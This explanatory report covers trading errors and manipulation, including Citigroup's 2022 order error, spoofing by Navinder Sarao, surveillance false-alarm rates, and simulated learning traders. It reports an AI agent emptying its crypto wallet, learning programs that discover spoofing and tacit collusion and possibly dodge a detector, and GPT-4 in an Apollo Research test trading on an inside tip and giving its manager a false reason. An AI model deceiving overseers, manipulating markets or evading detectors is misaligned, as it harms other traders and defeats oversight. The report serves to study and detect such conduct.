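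### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the error and then approved it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms behave in markets, describes what happened almost minute by minute, as does the Prudential Regulation Authority's notice.

On a British bank holiday, a client asked Citigroup's London firm to sell futures on a world share index. A trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The tool that could have worked out the basket was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system directly. It had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At nearly $7,700 a unit, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

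The trader checked the order's size in only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used minus 1 as the price and displayed minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for the sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the 711 concerned hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. A hard block cancels an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block only produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all" without reading the whole list. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, should have shown that the basket's value was far above $100 million, but because of the missing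 price it showed only that the value could not be found.

A second window then correctly displayed the number of orders left after the hard blocks and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader had to approve this total, which was more than 3,000 times too large, and clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444bn |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn |
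| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after starting to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls therefore stopped about 94% of the basket by value. Most of the rest went unsold because the trader had chosen an execution algorithm that spread the sales over the whole day. An algorithm that sold at once would have left much less time to cancel.

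Citigroup also had a team that monitored the desk's orders, but it was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that mainly served outside clients. Within six seconds of the start of trading, the second desk's monitoring system displayed 284 alerts for orders above $25 million, all traceable to one trader. Staff there did not pass them on. They were answering clients' questions about a fall in European shares, calling Citigroup's trading desks and searching news services for its cause.

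A second team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

By then the sale was long over. At 09:07 the trader had opened a risk screen to check how a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. The trader expected the desk to have a position of about $1.075 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead the screen showed an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell. It was growing quickly and was concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

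The algorithm sold for just under 14 minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Within the first five minutes, a broad index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. In their notices, the regulators write only that the fall "coincided" with the sales and do not estimate how much of it Citigroup caused.

### Why the warnings failed

Warnings failed at both firms, but for different reasons. Knight's emails went to a group that had no reason to treat them as urgent. Citigroup's pop-up went to the trader entering the order, who had to click before the order could proceed. This human check did not help, because the trader believed the basket was right and had just seen a number that seemed to confirm it.

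Habit probably also contributed. After a smaller error in November 2020, a Citigroup trader told the firm that traders often got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Traders learn to dismiss a warning when it usually means nothing and nobody asks why they overrode it. Researchers have found the same complacency in people who supervise reliable machines.

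A hard block can stop an order even if nobody notices the error, but someone has to put the block in the right place. Citigroup's order-entry system had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock. The basket's 349 orders averaged $1.3 billion, so most of them passed, even though their total was absurdly large. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, later set at $4 billion. That limit would have cancelled the entire order, but London only added it 11 days after the error.

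Hard limits can also go out of date. Another Citigroup control suspended orders in a stock if its price moved too far after they arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error, when Citigroup put it back to 5%. The FCA found that the lower threshold would have reduced the sales.

Still, a firm cannot make every warning a hard block. The client's trade that morning involved more than $1 billion, so a hard limit of $100 million would probably have stopped ordinary business. A limit of $4 billion, however, lets large errors through. If the trader had added a zero and entered $580 million, neither that limit nor the tighter per-stock limit that Citigroup later adopted would likely have caught it. Catching that error would have taken someone who knew that the client's trade called for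 $58 million.

Blocking an order can also lead to a human mistake. In May 2018 Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange's size limit worked as intended and rejected both orders as too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted the first part. They did not know that the purchase was paired with a sale, and they did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares with no sale to offset them and lost $2.7 million.

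An alert is most useful to someone who knows what normal trading looks like and can stop the program without first finding the cause. In 2022, the covering desk had the alerts but was not looking for a colleague's error. The trader knew what the position should have been, but neither monitoring team called, and the trader discovered the error while checking something else. Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted positions at once but could not trace their source.

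The evidence on human detection is mixed. At Citigroup, a person compared the position with what it should have been and noticed what two monitoring teams had missed. A program could have made the same comparison if someone had given it the expected position. The SEC thought a second technician at Knight could have found, days before the market opened, the server that the first had missed.

### A trading agent that gave away its tokens

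Regulators have not yet published anything comparable about a trading agent's error on a share exchange. The best-documented case is a crypto transfer, not an exchange trade. In February 2026 Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet with $50,000, access to trading services and a social media account, and let it act freely. He later explained in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, how the agent had emptied its wallet of one token.

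A stranger had created that token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent had also repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth and sent them to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed because the name of a function it called was too long. Pash started a new session and had the agent read its old conversations. The agent resumed the pattern from them but did not learn that it already held 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

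Pash at first suspected an attack, but then traced the mistake to the lost information. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes it to a misread request. Pash's explanation is more specific, and he ran the agent, but he is also the main source for the details. The OECD entry puts the value at $441,000, while Finder's *What happens to your money* puts it at about a quarter of a million. A large holding in such a token is hard to value because selling it all would push the price down.

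Other reports are weaker. In DL News' *Artificial intelligence is terrible at trading crypto. Here’s what could change that*, Nick Emmons described an agent that traded a different asset from the one he had requested, but he gave no record of the trade, and his company sells a competing approach.

Pash found out when people online began tagging him, and by then nobody could reverse the transfer. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have caught the mistake. So would comparing the tokens bought with the tokens sent, a check that would also have caught the error at Knight. A person asked to approve the transfer might have noticed the mistake too, especially if the request gave the value in dollars.

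Retail platforms offer some of these safeguards. In August 2026 Finder found that Coinbase let customers cap the size of an agent's trades and restrict which assets it could use. Robinhood also offers a cap, but it notifies customers only after each trade. A cap on each order would not stop an agent that repeated a $100 purchase all night. Knight's router also caused its losses about 100 shares at a time. Preventing this kind of loss requires a limit on the total amount traded, such as the balance of a separate account.

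## Manipulation that deceives trading programs

A limit on the total amount traded protects an agent's owner from the agent's own mistakes, but much less from someone who feeds the agent false information. A program can work as its makers intended, stay within every limit and still pay a bad price because another trader has filled the order book with orders he never meant to execute.

### Spoofing, layering and honest cancellation

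Spoofing is misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Layering is a form of spoofing in which a trader places several false orders at different prices, so that supply or demand looks deep as well as large. The trader usually has a smaller, real order on the other side of the book, and cancels the false orders once the real order is filled.

Cancelling an order is not suspicious in itself. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 300 shares at $9.99 and to sell 300 at $10.01. Prices then fall across the market, so the market maker cancels both orders and replaces them two cents lower. It may do this thousands of times a day and trade on only a few of its orders, but it was willing to trade on each one when it placed it. A spoofer doesn't want anyone to accept his false buy order, because he would then own shares he didn't want.

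The difference is what the trader intended when he placed the order. The order book doesn't record this, so exchanges infer it from the circumstances, as the law firm Cadwalader's *CME and ICE Disruptive Trading Practices Rules Summary Chart* explains. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the largest American futures exchange, introduced an explicit rule against spoofing in September 2014, though according to Subject to Inquiry's *New CME Rule Governing Disruptive Trading Practices* (2014), it only spelled out what older CME rules already covered.

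### A false signal in the order book

Many traders, and many of their programs, compare the quantity that others want to buy with the quantity on offer. A common measure is order-book imbalance:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the quantity bid for and A is the quantity offered. The result runs from −1, when there are only sellers, to 1, when there are only buyers.

Suppose the best prices for a share are $9.99 and $10.01, and a program buys 100 shares whenever I rises above 0.5. A spoofer has a real order to sell 100 shares at $10.01, part of the 500 on offer. He then adds a false order to buy 2,000 shares at $9.95, low enough that nobody is likely to sell to him.

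| Moment | Bid for (B) | Offered (A) | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the false order | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| With the false order | 2,500 | 500 | 0.67 |
| After the program buys and the spoofer cancels | 500 | 400 | 0.11 |

The program buys the spoofer's shares at $10.01 per share and predicts that the price will rise. If the price doesn't rise and the program sells at $9.99, it loses $2. The spoofer gains the same $2, because he would have received only $9.99 per share by selling at once. These sums are tiny, so spoofing is profitable only if the spoofer trades large quantities or does it repeatedly.

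The program's rule was reasonable, because a surplus of buyers often comes before a price rise when the orders are genuine. But the formula gives 2,000 shares in false orders the same weight as 2,000 in genuine ones, and the program has no other information.

A person watching the market has the same problem. On CME, the screen shows the total quantity at each of the ten best prices on either side, so she can't tell whether a bid for 2,000 contracts comes from one trader or fifty. If the owner had to approve the program's purchase, she would see the large bid as a good reason to approve it.

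A human trader might do better if the false orders stayed up for a while. Someone who watches one market all day may notice that a large block of orders moves away whenever the price approaches it, and stop trusting those orders. She can notice this without being told to look for it, which a program with a fixed rule cannot do. But once she notices it, a programmer can write the same test into the program, and the program will apply it to hundreds of markets at once.

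### What Navinder Sarao did

The best-documented spoofer, Navinder Sarao, traded from his home in west London. He traded the E-mini, a futures contract whose value is $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, described his methods in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). He later admitted the complaint's allegations, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

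In June 2009 Sarao asked for help adding functions to his off-the-shelf trading software. One was "cancel if close", which would cancel an order if the market price came near it. The resulting program placed four to six large sell orders at neighbouring prices, usually at least three price steps above the best offer. When the market moved, the program moved the whole block with it, typically in less than half a second. Other traders could see the orders but had almost no chance of buying from them.

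On 4 May 2010, just after 11:00 in Chicago, Sarao placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, together worth over $140 million. His program moved each order 152 times in 12 minutes, then cancelled them all without a trade. He ran the program 31 times that day. While it pushed the price down, he typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly lower, and when he switched it off he did the reverse. He bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, or about $13.50 per contract. That was barely more than the smallest possible price move, worth $12.50 a contract, so few of the traders on the other side would have noticed the loss.

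The orders themselves were far from ordinary:

| On 12 days that the CFTC examined | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average changes per order | 161 | fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without any trade | over 99% | under 49% of those of similar size |

The last row also shows why a surveillance rule can't rely on cancellations alone. Other traders may have cancelled almost half of their large orders too, and most of them were presumably honest.

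Sarao also spoofed by hand. On 3 March 2014 he placed an order to buy 2,000 contracts, worth about $184 million, and an order to sell 169 one price step higher. He sold 20, cancelled the buy order, and placed it again about four seconds later. Within a millisecond he had sold the remaining 149, and half a second after that he cancelled the buy order again. No person can react in a millisecond, so the buyers were almost certainly programs, unless their orders were already on the way. A trader watching the screen would have had about half a second to decide that the second buy order was false.

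In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted that he switched on the layering program about 3,650 times, placing nearly 20,000 orders and earning at least $9.7 million. His other methods brought the total to $12.9 million. That is about a third of the $40 million he made trading E-minis over the period, so either much of his trading was legitimate or prosecutors could not tie the rest to particular false orders.

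Sarao ran the program for more than four hours on 6 May 2010, the day of a flash crash in American shares. At 13:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall, his orders to sell 3,600 contracts almost equalled all the buy orders in the visible book. Over the previous two hours, they had made up 20–29% of the sell orders. If that range still applied at 13:40, the imbalance I was between −0.55 and −0.67, and without his orders it would have been between −0.42 and −0.60, which is less lopsided but still heavily weighted towards selling.

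### Who noticed, and why it took so long

Several people noticed Sarao's orders early on. LaBerta (2015), in *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement of the FBI agent on the case, gives most of this history:

| Date | What others noticed or asked | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | CME contacted Sarao about orders that he entered and cancelled before trading opened | The pattern continued until October; CME wrote to him in May 2010 |
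| March 2010 | CME told his broker about 1,613 error messages in five minutes; the broker's compliance staff saw a program deleting a "huge amount of orders" | Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what other traders do |
| July 2010 | Eurex, a German exchange, asked whether he entered and deleted orders by hand | He said he did everything by hand |
| May 2014 | The FCA in Britain sent him questions for the CFTC | He said he only "rarely" used orders that moved with the market |
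| February 2015 | Prosecutors charged him in secret | British police arrested him in April |

CME's letter about Sarao's pre-opening orders was dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. Sarao told his broker that he had phoned the exchange and told them "to kiss my ass". He kept using the layering program until at least April 2014, and the CFTC found that he was still spoofing in April 2015. The first charge came nearly five years after the broker discovered the program.

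An anonymous outsider who had studied the crash finally brought the case to the CFTC. The whistleblower's law firm, Hagens Berman, described "hundreds of hours" of data analysis. The firm had an interest in praising its client, but neither the CFTC nor the exchange has claimed to have started the case. This counts in favour of human detection, though it was very slow. The whistleblower worked from past data and could not have prevented anyone's losses on the day of the crash.

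The delay was partly due to the data the agencies used. The CFTC and SEC spent five months in 2010 studying the crash, but Andrei Kirilenko, one of the study's authors, told Bloomberg that they relied mainly on completed trades. A spoofer's false orders almost never become trades, so those records would show almost none of them. CME had a complete record of every order, with a code identifying the trader. Four days after the crash, it reported no "undue concentration of activity" among any type of trader. CME may have been referring to trades, since one man had placed at least a fifth of the sell orders in the visible book for two hours.

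A shortage of staff may also have contributed. After CME merged with the Chicago Board of Trade in 2007, the two exchanges cut their joint investigations staff from 59 to 46, the CFTC found in a review of their surveillance in 2008. Each person was then responsible for about 5 million contracts a month. The CFTC objected to the cuts, and the exchanges hired five more investigators in June 2009. In the same review, the CFTC found that the investigations they completed were thorough and generally prompt. But more than half of the 132 disciplinary cases it later examined at CME's four exchanges had taken over a year to close, according to MLex's *CME Group exchanges not promptly prosecuting possible rule breaches, CFTC says* (2014). The CFTC (2014) told the exchanges to keep enough enforcement staff, and advised two of them to keep developing ways to detect spoofing.

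Neither explanation accounts for what happened in 2010. CME's staff had the data and spotted the orders, and the broker's staff identified the program, but they accepted Sarao's answers. In July he told Eurex, in an email sent through his broker, that he entered and deleted every order himself. He seems to have used the same broker in March, when its compliance staff named the program in an email. Anyone who compared the two emails would have known that he was lying. The main failure was that nobody followed up on a warning, and more automatic alerts would not have fixed that.

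The case was also hard to prove because prosecutors had to show intent, and they hired consultants to go through almost 400 days of trading. American law did not specifically ban spoofing until 2011, when a statute passed the year before took effect, although manipulating prices was already illegal. But these difficulties don't explain why the exchange let him continue trading, since it could have acted under its own rules.

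A court ordered Sarao to pay $38.6 million and banned him from trading. He avoided more prison time because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other manipulators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He spent days with American officials going through videos he had made, as BloombergQuint's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader* reported.

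### How surveillance works

The simplest surveillance software applies pattern rules. A rule might flag any trader who places large sell orders, buys while those orders are still open and then cancels them within a few minutes. An analyst can see why such a rule raised an alert, but the rule only finds behaviour that somebody thought to describe.

Statistical models instead detect behaviour that is unusual for a given trader or market. Sarao's orders were about 70 times the average size, and his program changed them constantly, so a model could have flagged him without a definition of spoofing. It would also flag a pension fund making its largest purchase of the year. A learned model, such as a neural network, can combine many more signals, but an analyst may find it harder to determine why it raised an alert.

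Analysts then judge the alerts by looking at what the trader did on the other side of the book, checking for news that could explain the cancellations, and asking the broker or the trader for an explanation. In his 2014 reply to the FCA, Sarao said that his orders that moved with the market were there to catch any "blips". But an order meant to catch a brief price rise has to stay where it is while the price rises towards it, and his moved away. An analyst could have rejected his explanation from the order records alone.

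If the suspicion remains, the analyst opens an investigation, and a broker may have to report it to a regulator. In 2008 CME and the Chicago Board of Trade closed 484 investigations of trading practices and 81 disciplinary cases. A committee decided whether to bring charges, and nearly all the cases ended in a settlement. The year's fines came to about $2.1 million, and Sarao made over 40% of that amount on 4 May 2010.

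One reason to keep people in this process, according to the CFTC's 2008 review, is that even the best surveillance systems "do not set their own parameters or drive themselves". Investigators also used evidence from outside the order records. The clearest sign of Sarao's intent was his email asking for the "cancel if close" function, and software that searched only his orders could not have found that email.

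### Why most alerts are false

Abuse is rare, so even a very accurate detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 order sequences is abusive, where a sequence is a set of related orders from one trader. A detector catches 99% of the abusive sequences and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. For 10 million sequences:

| | Sequences | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 99 |
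| Honest | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

About 1 alert in 1,000 is real. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all takes more than 8,300 hours, or over four years of one person's work. With so many false alerts, people start to dismiss alerts by habit, as Citigroup's traders did with their pop-up warnings.

Raising the detector's catch rate from 99% to 100% would find one more abusive sequence but would not reduce the number of alerts to review. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alerts to be real. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would help a good deal, leaving 98 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 1 alert in 11 would be real.

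Repeated spoofing is also easier to detect. A detector this good would have flagged all or nearly all of Sarao's 31 sequences on 4 May 2010, whereas an honest trader with 31 sequences a day would set it off about once every three days. Adding up each trader's alerts should therefore quickly separate spoofers from honest traders, provided that the false alarms are random. Often they won't be, because a market maker whose honest strategy resembles spoofing will trigger the same alert every day, and an analyst will have to work out why. Someone who spoofs only once wouldn't stand out from the totals.

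Machine learning can identify orders capable of misleading other traders, but an investigator still has to find out which traders meant to mislead. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on detailed order records from a cryptocurrency exchange to estimate how each new order would affect the price. They used these estimates to calculate whether a spoofer could expect to profit from placing the order. Over four days in December 2024, 31% of large orders could have worked as spoofs, though the share that actually were spoofs was very probably much lower. The method is fast enough for an exchange to run while the market is open.

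It is also hard to measure how well such models detect real abuse, because confirmed examples arrive years late. Sarao did not admit to his 2010 orders until 2016. Unconfirmed cases stay labelled as honest trading in the data, so a model trained on those labels may learn to ignore such cases. Manipulators also adapt to detectors, so results on old cases are a poor guide to results on new ones.

### Orders that surveillance never receives

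All of this assumes that the software receives the orders. JPMorgan had good reason to make sure that it did, because in 2020 the CFTC ordered the bank to pay $920 million after its traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in metals and US Treasury futures over eight years.

In March 2024 two American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, fined JPMorgan about $348 million for gaps in its trading surveillance. The Comptroller's office found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading on at least 30 venues around the world. In May the CFTC added a $200 million penalty because billions of order messages on an American exchange had never entered the bank's surveillance systems. Most of these messages came from algorithmic trading firms that used JPMorgan's connection to the exchange. The bank said it had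 discovered the problem itself, and that its review had found no misconduct by employees or harm to clients.

A gap like this lowers the share of abuse that a detector catches without changing its test results. If a detector catches 99% of the abuse in the orders it receives, but a fifth of all orders never reach it, it catches only 79% of the total, assuming abuse is spread evenly. Analysts see no alerts from the missing venues, just as they would if trading there were honest. Citigroup's monitors missed the surge of orders in 2021 for a similar reason. A simple way to look for such a gap is to compare the number of orders the exchange received with the number that reached the surveillance system.

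A firm or exchange with complete data on its own trading can still miss the larger pattern. In 2010, CME and Eurex each questioned Sarao about his trading on its own market, and he gave each a separate excuse.

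## Manipulation and collusion that no person intended

Navinder Sarao revealed his intent in an email asking for a "cancel if close" function. If a learning algorithm learns that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, it may trade much as he did without anyone requesting it, so investigators will find no such email.

### What the law means by intent

In market-abuse law, intent is the purpose a person had when trading or placing an order. The American ban on spoofing in futures markets depends entirely on intent, because the statute defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (quoted in Byrd, 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*).

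Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing, but the agency's broader rule against fraud and manipulation covers reckless conduct.

Three cases need to be kept apart:

- **A person orders the abuse.** Sarao commissioned a program to layer false orders. The program was his tool and the intent was his.
- **A person foresees the abuse.** A manager sees in tests that a learning algorithm places large orders and cancels them just before they trade. She never asked for this, but she releases the program because it makes money. She is at least reckless, and a prosecutor could argue that she intended the result.
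- **A program learns the abuse unasked.** Nobody requested it and nobody noticed it in testing, so no person had the intent that the spoofing statute requires.

As knowledge spreads, firms can foresee more of what their trading programs might do. Once researchers have published experiments in which trading programs learn to spoof, a firm that never tested for spoofing will find it harder to claim that it didn't foresee it.

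### How a program learns to spoof

In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that have earned more. When the reward is profit, $100 from misleading other traders counts the same as $100 from a good forecast, and the other traders' losses are not counted.

Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. Byrd later asked whether an honest developer could produce a spoofer by accident. He put a learning trader into a simulated share market with 1,010 other programs, ten of which traded on order-book imbalance. The trader could buy, sell, place waiting orders to buy slightly below the market price, and cancel those orders, none of which is suspicious by itself.

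The learner came to behave like a spoofing program Byrd had written by hand. A detector trained on that program gave the learner an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an honest program 0. The learner earned between $24,000 and $121,000 a day on average, depending on the size of its waiting orders. A version that could not place or cancel waiting orders earned about $400.

The market was easy to manipulate because the ten imbalance traders never learned to treat the order book as unreliable. Still, the learner's reward included no term for spoofing.

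As a remedy, Byrd then multiplied the profit from each successful sale by one minus the detector's score, so that profits from apparent spoofing counted for little. The learner's average score fell to 0.07 and its profit to about $20,000 a day. Byrd treats this as success, but the imbalance traders' average losses were still about 50 times what they had been against an honest program. The learner may have stopped misleading them or found a variant that the detector missed. Byrd warns that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

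### A market with two learning speculators

One program can spoof alone, but collusion takes at least two. Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. Economists had already found that pricing programs in simulated shops can learn to do this. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether it could also happen in a securities market, where traders know different things and random trading blurs the price. Each period of their simulation runs as follows:

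1. A new asset appears, such as an option about to expire. Its value is random, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Two speculators know this period's value exactly. Each places an order without seeing the other's.
3. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the value, add a random order.
4. A market maker sees only the total and sets a price, balancing the cost of holding a large position against the cost of mispricing the asset.
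5. Other investors ignore news about the value. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above.
6. The value becomes known, and each speculator earns the value minus the price, multiplied by the size of its order.

A speculator's own buying pushes up the price it pays, and the other speculator's buying does too. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average and each unit ordered raises the price by 0.002, roughly what the paper's formulas imply for its main setting. Without noise, the profits would be:

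| | A orders | B orders | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | 56 | 56 |
| Both hold back | 125 | 125 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Only B holds back | 188 | 125 | 70 | 47 |

When both compete, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its order alone. When both order 125, they earn as much together as a perfect cartel would. But either could then earn more by raising its order to 188, so orders of 125 are hard to sustain without an agreement or a threat.

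Dou and colleagues measure collusion by how much of the cartel's extra profit the speculators capture:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, an average profit of 60.8 each would give about 0.75.

### How the speculators learn

Each speculator is a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of estimates. For every situation and every order size, the table holds an estimate of the profit to expect from now on. A situation consists of the previous period's price and value and the current value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

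new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01, so each new experience gets a weight of 1%, and ρ at 0.95, so profit one period away counts for 5% less than profit now. At first the program picks order sizes mostly at random, then it increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. By the time the random choices fade away, it has tried each of its 15 order sizes at random about 1.3 million times.

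The programs exchange no messages and have no information about who else is trading. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

With little noise trading and many of the investors who ignore news, Δ averaged about 0.75, but the extra profit was small. The programs earned about 10% more than competing speculators would in this setting, and even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more. The other investors lost about 108 per period, but they would have lost roughly 98 to two competing speculators who knew the asset's value. Collusion also made prices less accurate and the market less liquid.

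### Retaliation and bad luck

When there is little noise, the programs can infer fairly well from the last price how aggressively everyone traded. Early on, while both programs trade at random, large orders earn the most. Once both mostly place large orders, profits shrink and the programs lower their estimates for large orders. Small orders then start to look better after a moderate price move. Small orders keep price moves moderate, so both programs keep placing them. After an unusually large price move, however, large orders still have the higher estimate, so both programs trade aggressively for a period or two.

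Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. A speculator that trades too much moves the price, sets off fierce competition and loses more than it gained. Dou and colleagues checked for this by forcing one program to trade more for a single period. That program earned more at first, but then both programs traded aggressively and earned less. Shocks to the noise traders' order had similar effects, although a shock of only a quarter of a percent of a speculator's usual order set off no reaction. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' information, Δ dropped to zero, which is strong evidence that the programs sustained their profits by reacting to the price.

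With heavy noise, a program forced to trade more met no retaliation, yet both programs earned more than they would have by competing. The cause is a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders also buy. The price jumps and the program loses heavily, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders. It then rarely places another, so the effect of that bad luck on the estimate is never corrected. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the large order earns an unusually high profit and the estimate rises too far, but the program then repeats the order and the later results correct the error. Over time both programs stop placing large orders that would have been profitable. The same thing happens when few investors ignore the news, because the price then carries little information about what the speculators did.

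Dou and colleagues call retaliation "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial stupidity". A regulator could try to stop the retaliation by limiting how much programs remember, but the researchers warn that this may make the learning flaw worse.

### How far the result reaches

The paper is a working paper without peer review, though by July 2025 the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit it. The market it models has no order book, each asset lasts one period, no new competitors enter, and conditions stay the same for tens of millions of periods. If a period lasted one second, 20 million periods would fill more than three years of American trading hours. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. But each firm's simulator relies on that firm's guess about its rivals, so two programs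 trained separately might not coordinate when they meet. Collusion also weakened as the researchers raised the number of speculators towards nine.

Newer work removes some of these doubts. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) studied ten pairs of execution algorithms. Each algorithm had 100 shares to sell over ten periods, and selling fast pushed the price down for both algorithms in the pair. The algorithms were neural networks that received past prices and their own trades as inputs, but no information about each other. In all ten pairs, both algorithms sold at a lower cost than in the competitive equilibrium, mainly by selling less in the opening periods.

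Koulouris and Campajola then forced one program to sell more at the start, which would have been profitable if the other had carried on as before. The other program sold faster in periods two to five, and the deviating program lost more than it had gained. This happened in every pair, whichever program deviated. The retaliating program did about as well as if it had not reacted, even though it had more profitable and less damaging plans available. Each pair trained on about 400,000 periods, far fewer than the minimum of 20 million in the earlier experiment, although the two games differ too much for a strict comparison. The setting was still artificial, with two sellers and almost no random price movement.

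Other researchers doubt that such results always amount to collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites earlier findings that programs can seem to collude simply because they tried too few alternatives. Koulouris and Campajola checked their own programs for this and found that they had tried sales above and below the competitive level, and that costs during training had repeatedly come close to the competitive benchmark.

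The program's design matters too. According to the same review, prices may become competitive if a program also learns from what its other options would have earned. Such a program could discover that a large order had been unlucky without risking another. Dou and colleagues object that this requires an accurate model of the market, which real traders lack. Koulouris and Campajola describe a method by Sivachandran and Paleja that targets retaliation. It penalises programs during training for changing their behaviour in response to past events, and it reduced collusion in simulated pricing games.

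Most experiments have used two identical programs, and collusion is harder with more firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* says there is substantial evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in real markets, but that evidence concerns goods and services. The trading experiments of Byrd, Dou and Koulouris all took place in simulated markets, so they show that programs can learn to manipulate markets and collude, but not that this is common.

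Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say that there was none. He is right about ordinary usage, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. By their definition, traders collude when they earn more than they would by competing and each could briefly gain at the others' expense by deviating from the shared behaviour. They also concede that some economists would not count the learning flaw as collusion. The choice of word doesn't change the effect on other investors, but it matters in court because judges applying American antitrust law look for an agreement.

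### Evidence without messages or motives

Investigators usually prove collusion with messages, motives and testimony. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Investigators later found recordings of dealers pressing one another to keep to the practice. If two firms' learning algorithms produced such a pattern, outsiders could still find it in the prices, but there would be no recordings, and staff at both firms could truthfully testify that they had only instructed the algorithms to make a profit.

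A trading agent may give a false explanation for its trades. In 2023 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. The model traded on an inside tip, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Current models may behave differently.

Learned spoofing is the easier problem for surveillance. Large orders that are repeatedly cancelled leave the same trace whether a person designed the strategy or a program learned it. An exchange can detect the pattern and stop the trading under its own rules. The lack of intent is a problem mainly when prosecutors need to prove a crime.

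When trading programs learn to collude, the only evidence is orders that look ordinary but are smaller than they would have been under competition. To work out the competitive size, an analyst would need to know what each firm knew about the asset's value. A person monitoring either firm's program would see steady profits from modest orders and have little reason to stop it. A person approving each order would have no better reason to object. Removing the human supervisor therefore makes this kind of collusion only slightly harder to detect.

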